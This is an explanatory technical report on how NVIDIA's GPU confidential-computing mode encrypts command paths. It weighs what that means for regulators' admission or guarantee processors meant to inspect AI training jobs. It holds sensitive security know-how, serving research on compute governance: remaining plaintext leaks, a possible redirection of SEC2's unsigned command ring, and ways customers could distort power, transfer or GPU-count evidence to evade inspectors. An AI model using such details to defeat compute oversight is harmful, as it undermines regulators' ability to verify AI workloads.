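# Inspecting Workloads on Confidential GPUs: Encrypted Command Paths and Trust in the Inspector

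## The parties, the rule and the path of a GPU job

Confidential computing uses hardware features to keep data isolated and encrypted while a computer works on it, so that the computer's owner cannot read it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor needs the data decrypted, and whoever runs the machine can usually read it at that point. Makers of ordinary processors (CPUs) added this protection first. NVIDIA then extended it to its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models, starting with the generation that includes the H100. By September 2025, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud were renting out H100s with this mode switched on, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In that mode, the commands, programs and data that pass between CPU and GPU are encrypted.

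By contrast, some proposals for governing AI would put a small processor beside each AI chip to examine work before the chip runs it. One possible rule in an early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), would require an unexpired licence for computations in a given size range.

Suppose a national rule allows only approved jobs on a certain cluster of H100s. The regulator installs an admission processor where each GPU connects to its server, and this component must approve a job before the GPU runs it. If a customer submits a job in confidential mode, the admission processor receives ciphertext. It can block the job or let it through, but it cannot determine whether the job is approved by reading the ciphertext.

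### Who takes part, and who might cheat

The customer's code, model and data run on the GPU. The operator runs the server and its host, meaning the operating system, the administrators and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines). The inspector sets the rule for jobs and receives the result of the check, called the verdict, which is ideally a single word, either "admit" or "refuse". One organisation can hold two of these roles, which changes the problem considerably.

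| Setting | Customer | Operator | Inspector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud tenant under a domestic rule | A firm that rents GPUs | A cloud provider | A regulator, or the provider on its behalf |
| Developer that owns its cluster | The developer | The same developer | A regulator |
| Rival states verifying an agreement | A state or its AI laboratories | The same state | The other state, or a joint body |

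In the cloud setting, the tenant is the obvious party to suspect of cheating. It reaches the GPUs over a network and cannot open the server, so its best chance is to misdescribe its work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a developer that splits one large training run into consecutive pieces and declares them as unrelated runs. They suggest that under domestic regulation a cloud provider could act as a trusted intermediary and verify how its customers use the chips. Confidential mode removes much of what the provider would use to do that. The provider may also be tempted to copy a tenant's model, which confidential mode exists to prevent, or to overlook a violation by a large customer.

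A developer with its own cluster has physical access to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne class such a firm as a covert adversary, one that cheats only while it expects to escape detection. Fear of whistleblowers keeps the number of people involved in cheating small, and random inspections would limit physical tampering to a few chips that the firm could plausibly report as lost. But Petrie and Aarne also cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. Confidential mode protects the customer from the operator, but here they are the same firm, so the encryption keeps out only the inspector, apart from thieves and rogue insiders.

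States have more people and better tools. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a state cheating in secret could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. It may also have helped design or make the checking hardware, which would have given it a chance to plant a weakness. If the agreement calls for enforcement as well as verification, the check must also withstand a state that breaks the agreement openly and assigns thousands of experts to defeating the check. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an inspecting state might use the checking system to sabotage its rival's accelerators, either by shutting them down openly or by causing subtle errors. They compare the subtle kind to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. A domestic regulator answers to the same courts as the firms it inspects, but rival states have no such common authority.

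### A job without encryption

Following one job on an ordinary server with confidential mode off shows what a check would have to read. A job here means everything a customer runs from start to finish, and it may contain thousands of GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a program that runs on the GPU's compute cores and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. In *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, Finn traces a very small kernel that adds two lists of about a million numbers on an RTX 4090. (CUDA is NVIDIA's programming interface.) The launch goes roughly as follows.

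1. The first time the program launches the kernel, NVIDIA's driver on the CPU copies the kernel's machine code into GPU memory.
2. The driver places the kernel's arguments, here the addresses of the lists and their length, in a small region that the cores read as constants.
3. It fills in a launch descriptor, which NVIDIA calls the Queue Meta Data. The descriptor holds the launch settings (4,096 blocks of 256 threads in this case), the registers and shared memory that each needs, and two addresses, one for the code and one for the arguments.
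4. It writes this descriptor, along with other commands, into the pushbuffer, a block of memory holding commands for the GPU to fetch and execute.
5. It adds an entry to the command ring, a circular list that NVIDIA calls the GPFIFO. The entry contains the start address and length of the new stretch of pushbuffer. The driver then moves a cursor forward to show that the ring has grown.
6. It rings the doorbell: it writes the number of its channel, or work queue, to a register on the GPU.
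7. The GPU reads the new ring entry, fetches that stretch of pushbuffer and hands the descriptor to a unit that spreads the threads over the cores. The cores then fetch the code from GPU memory and run it.

Anyone who can read the right memory at the right moment can therefore read the commands. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, showed how to do so on an A40, an older data-centre GPU. The driver normally writes to the doorbell without going through the operating system, so the operating system has no natural point at which to inspect the commands. To create one, they modified the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver to set a hardware watchpoint on the doorbell's address, so that each write paused the program and transferred control to their own code. That code used the channel number to find the ring,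 followed the newest entry to the pushbuffer, decoded the commands, and then passed the doorbell value on to the GPU so that the launch could go ahead.

Their aim was performance analysis, but an admission processor could work at the same point and withhold the doorbell value when a job fails the check. GPUs since NVIDIA's Turing generation do not watch the ring cursor by themselves, as Finn notes, so a launch waits until the doorbell rings. Withholding one doorbell write is not enough, because the value contains only the channel number. On the next write, the GPU would read the cursor and take up every waiting entry, including the refused one. The processor therefore has to hold the whole channel or erase the entry.

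A second place to read the commands is the PCIe link, which connects the CPU and the GPU. On the A40 that Yan and colleagues used, the ring sat in GPU memory and the pushbuffer in the server's main memory; on Finn's RTX 4090 both sat in main memory. In both layouts the commands have to cross the link. With a check in main memory, a hostile driver might rewrite the pushbuffer after the processor has read it and released the doorbell, but before the GPU fetches it. A device on the link avoids this problem because it reads the same bytes that the GPU receives.

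The launch command alone would not reveal what the kernel does, because the descriptor contains the address of the code, and the code itself crossed earlier, in step 1. To enforce a list of approved kernels, an admission processor would have to compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each piece of code as it arrives, record where in GPU memory it went, and make sure that nothing has overwritten it since. It would also have to monitor more than one route into that memory. On the A40, under a 2025 version of CUDA, Yan and colleagues found that copies to the GPU smaller than 24 KiB travelled inside the pushbuffer, while a separate copy engine on the GPU moved larger ones.

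CUDA Graphs widen the gap between launch and content by letting a program upload a whole sequence of kernels once and trigger it repeatedly. With CUDA 11.8, launching a chain of 2,000 kernels took 45,476 bytes of commands and several rings of the doorbell. With CUDA 13.0, it took 2,216 bytes and one ring. A check that reads only the launch would get about one byte per kernel, so it would also need a record of what the program uploaded before. Many of the commands also use internal NVIDIA terms with no public documentation, and Yan and colleagues measured the commands' volume rather than guess at their meaning. An inspector without NVIDIA's help would have the same trouble interpreting them, even in plaintext.

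### Confidential virtual machines, attestation and authenticated encryption

Confidential mode starts on the CPU side with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of the H100, describes how Intel's and AMD's versions do this. Each virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller applies it to all data moving between the chip and the machine's private memory. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but reading its private memory yields ciphertext. External devices cannot read that memory either, so data for a device goes out, already encrypted, through a staging buffer in shared memory, which the host can read.

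A GPU has to work on plaintext, so NVIDIA's design places it inside the customer's trust boundary, the set of hardware and software that can read or alter the customer's job and that the customer must therefore trust. With confidential mode on, the boundary includes the CPU, the software inside the virtual machine, and the GPU with its firmware, but not the host or the PCIe link. Here, "trusted" has the narrow meaning given in *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls an element "trusted" if another element relies on it for critical requirements and "trustworthy" if it deserves that reliance. The customer trusts NVIDIA's firmware in this narrow sense, whether or not the firmware has flaws.

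Attestation, a signed report of the firmware and software a device has loaded, gives the customer some ground for that reliance. The report is rooted in a key built into the hardware. Gu and colleagues explain that the H100 derives the key that signs the report from a secret fused into the chip at manufacture, combined with hashes of particular firmware. The report has 64 records, each with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. A verifier in the customer's virtual machine first checks a chain of certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root certificate, then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. Bartock and colleagues use attestation to protect an AI model. The owner encrypts the model, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes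 attestation.

Traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU relies on authenticated encryption, which has two properties. A reader without the key cannot recover the message, and cannot change it without the receiver noticing. Both matter for an admission processor. In the common scheme AES-GCM, the sender uses the secret key and a number that it never repeats under that key to generate a stream of random-looking bits, and combines them with the message bit by bit:

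ciphertext = message XOR stream

XOR gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ, so the receiver can recover the message by generating the same stream and applying XOR again. This hides the message but doesn't protect it from tampering. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so someone who knew the layout of a command could change its address field without reading it. AES-GCM therefore adds a tag, a short value computed from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two differ. The number must never repeat because encrypting two messages with the same stream lets an eavesdropper compute the XOR of the messages, and can also let an attacker forge tags.

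The customer's driver and the GPU derive the session keys for this traffic when they connect, and the host never holds them. An admission processor on the host's side does not hold them either, so it cannot read a command or replace a forbidden one with a harmless one. It can still drop or delay traffic, because confidential computing does not guarantee that a job will run. Gu and colleagues put denial of service by the host outside what the technology defends against. The processor can therefore refuse a job without a key, but it has no basis for choosing which jobs to refuse.

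### The guarantee processor

The leading design for a check of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The design puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and has access to the information and instructions going in and out. If someone opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and can also permanently disable the chip.

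The guarantee processor can be used only for verification. A developer might use it to prove that training a model took fewer than a given number of arithmetic operations, without disclosing the exact number. If it also enforces rules, it is an admission processor. The design leaves open who writes the rules, from the chip's owner up to a quorum of states. The device could block the chip unless it received a firmware update at set intervals, for example every three months. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and auditable because the device is meant to replace a trusted inspector, and they doubt that the major powers could find any institution they would all trust in that role.

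The data an inspector must read depends on the rule and on how far the inspector trusts the GPU. Petrie and Aarne consider the GPU's memory, the kernels sent to it, traffic between GPUs, the chip's performance counters and its power use. Kernels are good evidence if the GPU runs them as sent. If the inspector doubts that, the guarantee processor can recompute a random sample of the results. To check one of the 192 compute units on a Blackwell chip, the generation after Hopper, the processor would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. Traffic between GPUs matters because each chip alone may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, whatever the cluster as a whole is computing. Power use is hard to falsify without physical changes to the hardware, but it is much coarser evidence than the code.

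Petrie and Aarne estimate that each GPU runs ten kernels a second, with a one-kilobyte record for each, which comes to 10 kilobytes a second. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce a gigabyte of records every second. That is too much for each device to keep a full copy, so the devices would have to divide up the analysis of a large job.

Most of this evidence assumes that the guarantee processor can read plaintext. It can in the flexHEG design, because it shares the enclosure with the chip and can encrypt data on the way out. In the strongest version, it is an "interlock" on the chip's only data path. On an H100 in confidential mode, decryption happens inside the GPU, so data passing a guarantee processor at the host connection is still encrypted. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks third-party devices from reading GPU memory directly, and that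 NVIDIA might have to change this.

A redesigned chip would avoid the clash, but Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. They want large-scale deployment by 2027, which favours retrofits, and a retrofit has to work with whatever encryption the GPU already has.

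## How confidential mode hides a job from the host

Confidential mode hides the command ring, the pushbuffer and the kernel code from the host. Much of what outsiders know about how it works on the H100 comes from a study by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, whose final version appeared at MLSys 2026. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine, added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers inside that machine, and compared the logs with NVIDIA's patents and presentations. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so they inferred what happens inside the GPU from the messages going in and out. The CUDA driver, which launches the GPU kernels, is also closed.

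### Starting the GPU

The host controls whether a GPU runs in confidential mode. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint presentation by NVIDIA and Microsoft, the hypervisor or the server's management controller writes the setting to a memory chip attached to the GPU, and it takes effect at the next reset. During the reset, the GPU's firmware wipes the GPU's memory and any old keys, puts up firewalls, and only then opens the PCIe connection. An operator that wanted to read jobs could therefore leave confidential mode off, but the attestation report records the mode, so a customer who checks the report would notice before sending any data.

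The GPU starts its security units in a fixed order, and it runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. The Foundation Security Processor, or FSP, comes first. Read-only code on the chip checks the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate controller chip checks it as well. Next comes the GSP, which manages the GPU. Its firmware ships with NVIDIA's driver, so it has to pass through memory that the host can reach:

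1. The driver puts two firmware images in unprotected memory and sends the FSP the address of the first, along with its hash and signature.
2. The FSP copies the first image into the GPU, checks the signature and lets the image run.
3. That image copies in the GSP's main firmware, checks it in the same way and starts it.

If the host altered either image on the way, the check would fail. Gu and colleagues cite a forum post in which an NVIDIA engineer says the GSP then starts SEC2, the unit that verifies submitted work. They could not observe that step because it takes place entirely inside the chip.

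NVIDIA's sources differ on which unit switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report. It is the FSP according to the company's 2023 presentation, but SEC2 according to its patents. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security, since the customer has to trust both units anyway. It would matter more to someone who wanted to add an inspection step to the firmware, though they would need NVIDIA's cooperation in either case because the firmware is signed.

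### The key exchange and the 44 keys

While the GSP starts, NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine opens a session with it under SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity and set up an encrypted channel. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from NVIDIA, say that the two sides agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, both know a large prime number p and a base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends A = g^a mod p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends B = g^b mod p. Each side then raises what it received to the power of its own secret number:

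shared secret = B^a mod p = A^b mod p = g^(ab) mod p

The host can record A and B as they cross the link, but for a large enough p nobody knows a practical way to compute a, b or the shared secret from them. An admission processor that only listens therefore gets nothing useful. It could instead try to answer the driver in the GPU's place and run a second exchange with the GPU. Diffie-Hellman alone does not prevent this, so the customer also needs proof that a genuine GPU is at the other end, which the GPU's certificates provide.

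The driver and the GPU use the shared secret to derive 44 session keys, each for a particular kind of traffic. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine includes two open-source drivers that run inside the operating system. One manages the GPU, and the other, which NVIDIA calls the UVM (Unified Virtual Memory) driver, moves data between CPU and GPU memory. The closed-source CUDA driver runs inside the customer's application.

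| Unit in the GPU | Traffic | Keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSP | Management commands from the driver, and the replies | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers that the GSP makes for the driver, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, one key for each of two kinds | 2 |
| SEC2 | Submitted work: an encryption key and a signing key for applications, and another pair for the operating system's drivers | 4 |
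| SEC2 | Commands that erase GPU memory: an encryption key and a signing key | 2 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data: 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 levels (application or operating system) | 32 |

The GSP and SEC2 have six keys each, and the copy engines have 32. SEC2 can decrypt messages and check signatures, but it cannot encrypt, so none of its keys protect traffic from SEC2 back to the driver. Its task-completion signals cross the link in plaintext, which is one of the remaining leaks. Gu and colleagues also found that the erase commands are signed but not encrypted, even though an encryption key for them exists.

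Several channels can share one copy engine's keys, but each channel keeps its own counters, one for each direction, for the never-repeating numbers that AES-GCM needs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver uses its own count and ignores any number sent with the message. If the host records a valid message and sends it again, the receiver's count has advanced, so the tag no longer matches.

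The same counters limit what an admission processor can do without keys. If it removes one encrypted transfer from a channel, the driver will have advanced its counter for that message and the GPU will not, so the GPU should reject every later transfer on that channel. If so, the processor cannot drop a single transfer without stopping the channel, and probably the job with it.

NVIDIA's software can also replace the copy engines' keys during a session. Version 580 of the driver did not yet support this on Blackwell GPUs or in the H100's eight-GPU mode, according to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). In the eight-GPU mode, a customer who wants new keys has to restart the virtual machine.

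### The firewall around registers and memory

On an ordinary server, the host can read the GPU's memory, so encrypting the traffic alone would achieve little. A PCIe device exposes parts of itself as address windows that the CPU can read and write. On a GPU, one window covers the control registers and others give access to its memory.

Gu and colleagues measured how much of the H100's 16 MB register window confidential mode closes to the host. They read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with the mode off and then with it on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 returned a value that was neither zero nor an error code. A zero could mean that a register is hidden or that it never existed. The host still needs some access, for example to reset the GPU, but NVIDIA does not document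 what the 1,042 visible fields contain, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why each one has to stay open.

Most of the GPU's memory becomes the protected region, and Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the rules that guard it. One firewall blocks the CPU from reaching the region over PCIe, and another blocks other GPUs from reaching it over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Copy engines can move data out of the region only in encrypted form. The compute cores, which run the customer's GPU kernels, cannot read or write outside the region. A customer who wanted to show the host an intermediate result would therefore have to send it out through a unit that encrypts it, then have software in the virtual machine decrypt it and pass it on.

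Data inside the region is in plaintext. The H100's memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and the design does not defend against someone who cuts open the package and probes it. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory outside the package, encrypts the traffic to that memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

Confidential mode also removes two kinds of evidence that Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to read. The GPU disables its performance counters because they could reveal what it is computing. The mode also rules out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets other devices such as network cards read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that uses the same encrypted paths and leaves the counters on, but the attestation report shows that the GPU is in this mode, and the GPU then fails the standard check.

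### What the customer checks before launch

Once the session is open, the customer can request the GPU's attestation report. The verifier in the virtual machine checks the chain of five certificates using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies part of the chain. It queries one NVIDIA online service to check whether any of the certificates has been revoked, and downloads the reference measurements for that driver and firmware version from a second NVIDIA service.

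Besides firmware, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list measurements of fuses set at manufacture, the state of the firewalls and debugging interfaces, and the confidential-computing settings in force. None of these measurements covers the customer's own GPU kernels, which limits what an inspector could conclude from a report.

The driver accepts no work until the GPU is in a ready state, which the customer's software sets if all checks pass. This is a kind of admission gate, but it protects the customer from the operator, and the customer controls it. According to NVIDIA's release notes, users can set the ready state themselves, without the attestation software. A customer who has no reason to doubt the GPU, such as a developer with its own cluster, can therefore skip the checks.

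### The same job, encrypted

The small job from the previous section added two lists of about a million numbers. In confidential mode the lists leave the virtual machine like this:

1. The CUDA driver encrypts the data inside the virtual machine's private memory and writes the ciphertext, with its tag, to a staging buffer.
2. A copy engine on the GPU reads the ciphertext from the staging buffer over PCIe.
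3. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes it into the protected region.

Results return by the reverse route. Each transfer takes longer than on an ordinary server because the data goes through the CPU's encryption code and is copied an extra time.

Launching work is harder to protect than copying data. The commands must end up in the protected region, where the CPU cannot write, and the GPU must find them without relying on a command ring that the host could edit. Gu and colleagues worked out how the open-source UVM driver does this for its own commands, such as those that update the GPU's page tables (the maps from the addresses a program uses to physical memory).

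The driver writes its first commands to SEC2 in plaintext, in a pushbuffer that the host can read, and signs them with an HMAC, a tag that depends on both the message and a secret key. These commands follow a predefined pattern and contain no secrets, so they need protection only against changes. SEC2 checks the signature and runs the commands, which set up 16 pairs of channels, enough for the most launches the driver can have under way at once. Each pair has a work-launch channel, which starts jobs, and a launch-confirmation channel, which tracks those jobs and resets the work-launch channel for its next use. The rings, cursors and pushbuffers of all 32 channels sit in the protected region, so the host cannot read or edit them.

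SEC2 also loads a short fixed program into each pair, and from then on the driver can launch commands through it:

1. The driver picks a free work-launch channel. It encrypts the new pushbuffer with the key of the copy engine that serves the channel, and places the ciphertext in the staging buffer.
2. It writes a second, short set of commands that say where the pushbuffer is and how to start it. It encrypts these as well and puts them in the staging buffer.
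3. The channel's fixed program, already in the protected region, copies in the short set and decrypts it.
4. The short set runs. It copies in the new pushbuffer, decrypts it, writes the ring entry and cursor for another copy engine's channel inside the protected region, and starts that channel.
5. The short set then signals the confirmation channel, which moves the work-launch channel's cursor two steps forward, back to the fixed program and ready for the next launch.
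6. As each part finishes, the GPU writes an encrypted completion signal to the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts it.

The new pushbuffer is in plaintext only inside the virtual machine and the GPU. An observer using Yan and colleagues' method from the host could not reach the ring or read the pushbuffer.

The host can still partly influence SEC2's own channel, because that channel's ring and cursor stay unsigned in open memory. An attacker could change them to point SEC2 at a different pushbuffer. Gu and colleagues expect the attack to fail, since SEC2 should reject commands that lack a valid signature. An admission processor on the host's side would face the same obstacle if it tried to insert its own commands.

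Everything in that sequence concerns the UVM driver. The customer's GPU kernels go through the CUDA driver, for which there is much less evidence. Gu and colleagues wrote a test program that allocated memory, copied data and launched a kernel, and they replaced the encryption library that CUDA relies on with a modified version that recorded each call. They saw the CUDA driver fetch two sets of application-level keys from the open driver, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines, and use them in the encryption library. They could not follow the launch itself, because the CUDA driver handles it without involving the operating system's drivers. They call the rest of their account reasoned speculation.

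| Part of the job | Likely protection in confidential mode | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input data and results | A copy engine's key; through the staging buffer | NVIDIA's documents describe this path, and the keys that CUDA fetched fit it |
| Kernel code | Same path as the data | Inferred from its size and from the ordinary launch; NVIDIA says that kernels travel encrypted |
| Arguments and launch descriptor | Ciphertext in the staging buffer, which SEC2 or a similar unit fetches, checks and decrypts | Inferred |
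| Pushbuffer, command ring and cursor | In the protected region, or encrypted in the staging buffer | Inferred from the UVM driver; NVIDIA says that command buffers travel encrypted |

Gu and colleagues list the confidentiality and integrity of the CUDA path as unknown in their summary of the six data paths they studied. NVIDIA's statements support the general picture, but they are a vendor's claims, not test results, and their details differ slightly from Gu and colleagues' account. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's 2023 slides place the encrypted CUDA command buffers in a small unprotected part of the GPU's own memory, whereas Gu and colleagues suggest the staging buffer on the CPU side. The host would see ciphertext in either place, but an inspector that needs to know where each command is and which key protects it would have to ask NVIDIA or reverse-engineer the CUDA driver. If kernel code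 does use the copy engines' keys, the same keys protect the customer's program and data, so an inspector could not be given a key to the program alone.

### Trusted I/O: encryption in the hardware

A newer approach, Trusted I/O, removes the need for a staging buffer. AMD's white paper on its version describes a virtual machine that checks a device's identity and configuration, then lets the device work directly in private memory. Intel's counterpart is TDX Connect. Both rely on two additions to the PCIe standard. TDISP (the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential virtual machine, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the traffic in hardware.

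Gu and colleagues outline how a virtual machine would accept a GPU. The host first contacts a security manager inside the GPU. A trusted component on the CPU side verifies the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the CPU lets the GPU read and write that machine's private memory, and a marker on each encrypted packet identifies it as trusted traffic. The driver no longer has to encrypt each transfer and copy it to open memory.

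This would change an inspector's options in two ways. First, commands would no longer pass through host-readable memory, even as ciphertext, so an inspector could not monitor the staging buffer. Second, the CPU's trusted component and the GPU would set up the encrypted link, and the hardware at each end, rather than the customer's driver, would encrypt the traffic. An inspector that had arranged to receive session keys from the driver would probably need a new arrangement.

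Access to the data also depends on where the encryption ends. Servers often have a PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPUs, and the standard allows two arrangements. With link encryption, each pair of neighbouring ports has its own keys, so a switch decrypts every packet and encrypts it again for the next hop. With selective encryption, the CPU's port and the GPU share the keys, and the switch can read the packets' routing information but not their contents. An admission processor built as a switch could read plaintext under link encryption, and the customer would have to trust it. Under selective encryption, it could read no more than it can today. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any switch on the path has to support "IDE flow through" for TDISP to work, which suggests end-to-end encryption.

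Hardware support arrived well before working software. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper presents TDISP and IDE as an alternative to staging buffers on Blackwell GPUs with suitable CPUs, firmware and drivers, but elsewhere describes this kind of encryption as "in the future". Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, report that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only staging buffers. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, with more support planned for later versions.

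### Several GPUs at once

A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which exchange data, usually over NVLink and the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs in a server. NVIDIA's 2023 design for Hopper treated these links as untrusted. A copy engine in the sending GPU would encrypt the data and write it to unprotected memory in the receiving GPU, where another copy engine would decrypt it into the protected region.

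Protected PCIe, the multi-GPU mode that NVIDIA released for Hopper, assigns all eight GPUs and four switches in a server to one confidential virtual machine. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through staging buffers, but traffic between the GPUs is in plaintext. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, attribute the lack of encryption to performance. According to NVIDIA, the mode became generally available with CUDA 12.8, and its release notes limit it to air-cooled servers with eight GPUs.

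In this mode the customer has to trust that nobody taps the NVLink connections inside the server. Those connections are also one of the few places where an inspector can see plaintext on Hopper, and Petrie and Aarne count traffic between GPUs as useful evidence of what a cluster is computing. However, the inspector would need physical access to the connections, and would see the data that the GPUs exchange but not the commands and code from the CPU.

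Blackwell closes the gap with encryption hardware built into NVLink, which runs at or near the full speed of the link, according to a reply from NVIDIA's side in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. A user later reported eight-GPU B200 servers working with full NVLink encryption on driver 590. NVIDIA now lists the mode for its HGX B200 and B300 servers, with up to eight GPUs, and reports inference at up to 98% of unprotected speed in its own benchmarks.

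| Hardware | Between CPU and GPU | Between GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200, one GPU per virtual machine | Software encryption through staging buffers | No traffic |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | Software encryption through staging buffers | Plaintext over NVLink |
| B200 or B300, one GPU per virtual machine | Software encryption through staging buffers, as of driver 590 | No traffic |
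| B200 or B300, all GPUs in one virtual machine | Software encryption through staging buffers, as of driver 590 | Hardware encryption over NVLink |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted, according to announcements | Encrypted, according to announcements |

These modes are less flexible than the table might suggest. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software, which packages these features for cloud use, require the operator to put either all or none of a server's GPUs into confidential mode. A customer who wants several GPUs in one virtual machine has to take the whole server. A training run on thousands of GPUs would therefore span many virtual machines. Because GPUDirect RDMA does not work in confidential mode, data moving between servers must pass through the virtual machines' memory, and their software must encrypt it for the network. The notes list only servers with Intel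 and AMD processors, not the racks that pair Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPU.

### Vera Rubin and AMD's accelerators

NVIDIA's next generation extends the protected area from a server to a rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines its Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs, as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment (a hardware-protected area). StorageReview reports that the protection covers the CPUs, the GPUs and all the NVLink connections, with every bus encrypted. At a press briefing, NVIDIA attributed this to the Vera CPU's confidential-computing features, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The rack has since entered production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's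 confidential computing.

These accounts come from NVIDIA's announcements and the trade press. Gu and colleagues tested only an H100, so Rubin may not have the same 44 keys or 16 channel pairs. Rubin's physical layout is also different. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page attributes the rack's near-unencrypted speed to NVLink and to NVLink-C2C, a direct chip-to-chip connection between the CPUs and GPUs. An admission processor designed to sit between a server's PCIe slot and a GPU would probably not fit on that connection. Anyone who wanted a check there would have to persuade NVIDIA to build it into the rack.

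AMD's accelerators have much less public documentation than NVIDIA's. AMD advertises signed firmware, attestation and encrypted GPU communication for its MI350P, and suggests pairing it with AMD CPUs that support confidential virtual machines. AMD also says that extending confidential computing from the CPU to accelerators depends on a shared protocol such as TDISP. AMD (2026) promised "advanced security" when it launched the MI400 series, without explaining what that involves. No public document appears to describe an AMD counterpart to the H100's protected region and encrypted launch path, or to identify the keys that protect a job on its way to the GPU. An inspector planning a check for a mixed cluster would need those details from AMD to tell whether a design for NVIDIA's GPUs would also work on AMD's.

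## Establishing what can be known without reading the job

Confidential mode does not hide how many GPUs a customer uses, how long they run or how much electricity they draw. An inspector outside the encrypted path can use these quantities to check some rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. They are not enough to check the rule in the first section, which admits only approved jobs, because that rule depends on the content of the job.

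### What stays visible from outside

| Observation | Where the inspector can get it | How a customer could distort it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of GPUs | The host's record of which GPUs it gave to which virtual machine | Spread the job over several accounts or providers |
| Running time | The host's record of when each virtual machine started and stopped | Leave GPUs idle, which only makes the job look larger |
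| Power | A meter on a GPU's supply cable, a rack or the whole site | Rearrange the work, usually at a cost in speed |
| Size and timing of transfers | The staging buffer or the PCIe link | Add dummy data or change the batches |
| Traffic between servers | The network switches | Add dummy data or change the batches |
| Queue metadata | Plaintext headers in shared memory | Run a modified driver |

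Anyone watching the staging buffer can see when data moves. They can also see roughly how much, because AES-GCM produces ciphertext as long as the message, plus a short tag.

Some restrictions on confidential mode make the other records easier to interpret. In its *Secure AI Operations Guide*, NVIDIA (2025) lists two features for sharing one GPU, Multi-Instance GPU and Multi-Process Service, as unsupported, so a power reading for one GPU should reflect one customer's use. According to the guide, the session keys are also lost when the driver shuts down, and a new session requires a reset. The host should be able to log these resets and use them to record when each session starts and ends.

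A cloud provider's logs are reasonable evidence about a tenant. A developer that owns its cluster writes the logs itself, so an inspector would need its own meters and a physical count of the GPUs.

### Performance counters and basic readings

A GPU's performance counters record in detail what its cores are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes WAVE, a monitoring system that uses 24 of these counters to identify families of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy, although collecting them makes the job 13 to 54 times slower. Confidential mode makes these counters unavailable. According to NVIDIA's guide, firewalls also block its Nsight developer tools, and CUDA's measurements of elapsed time become inaccurate.

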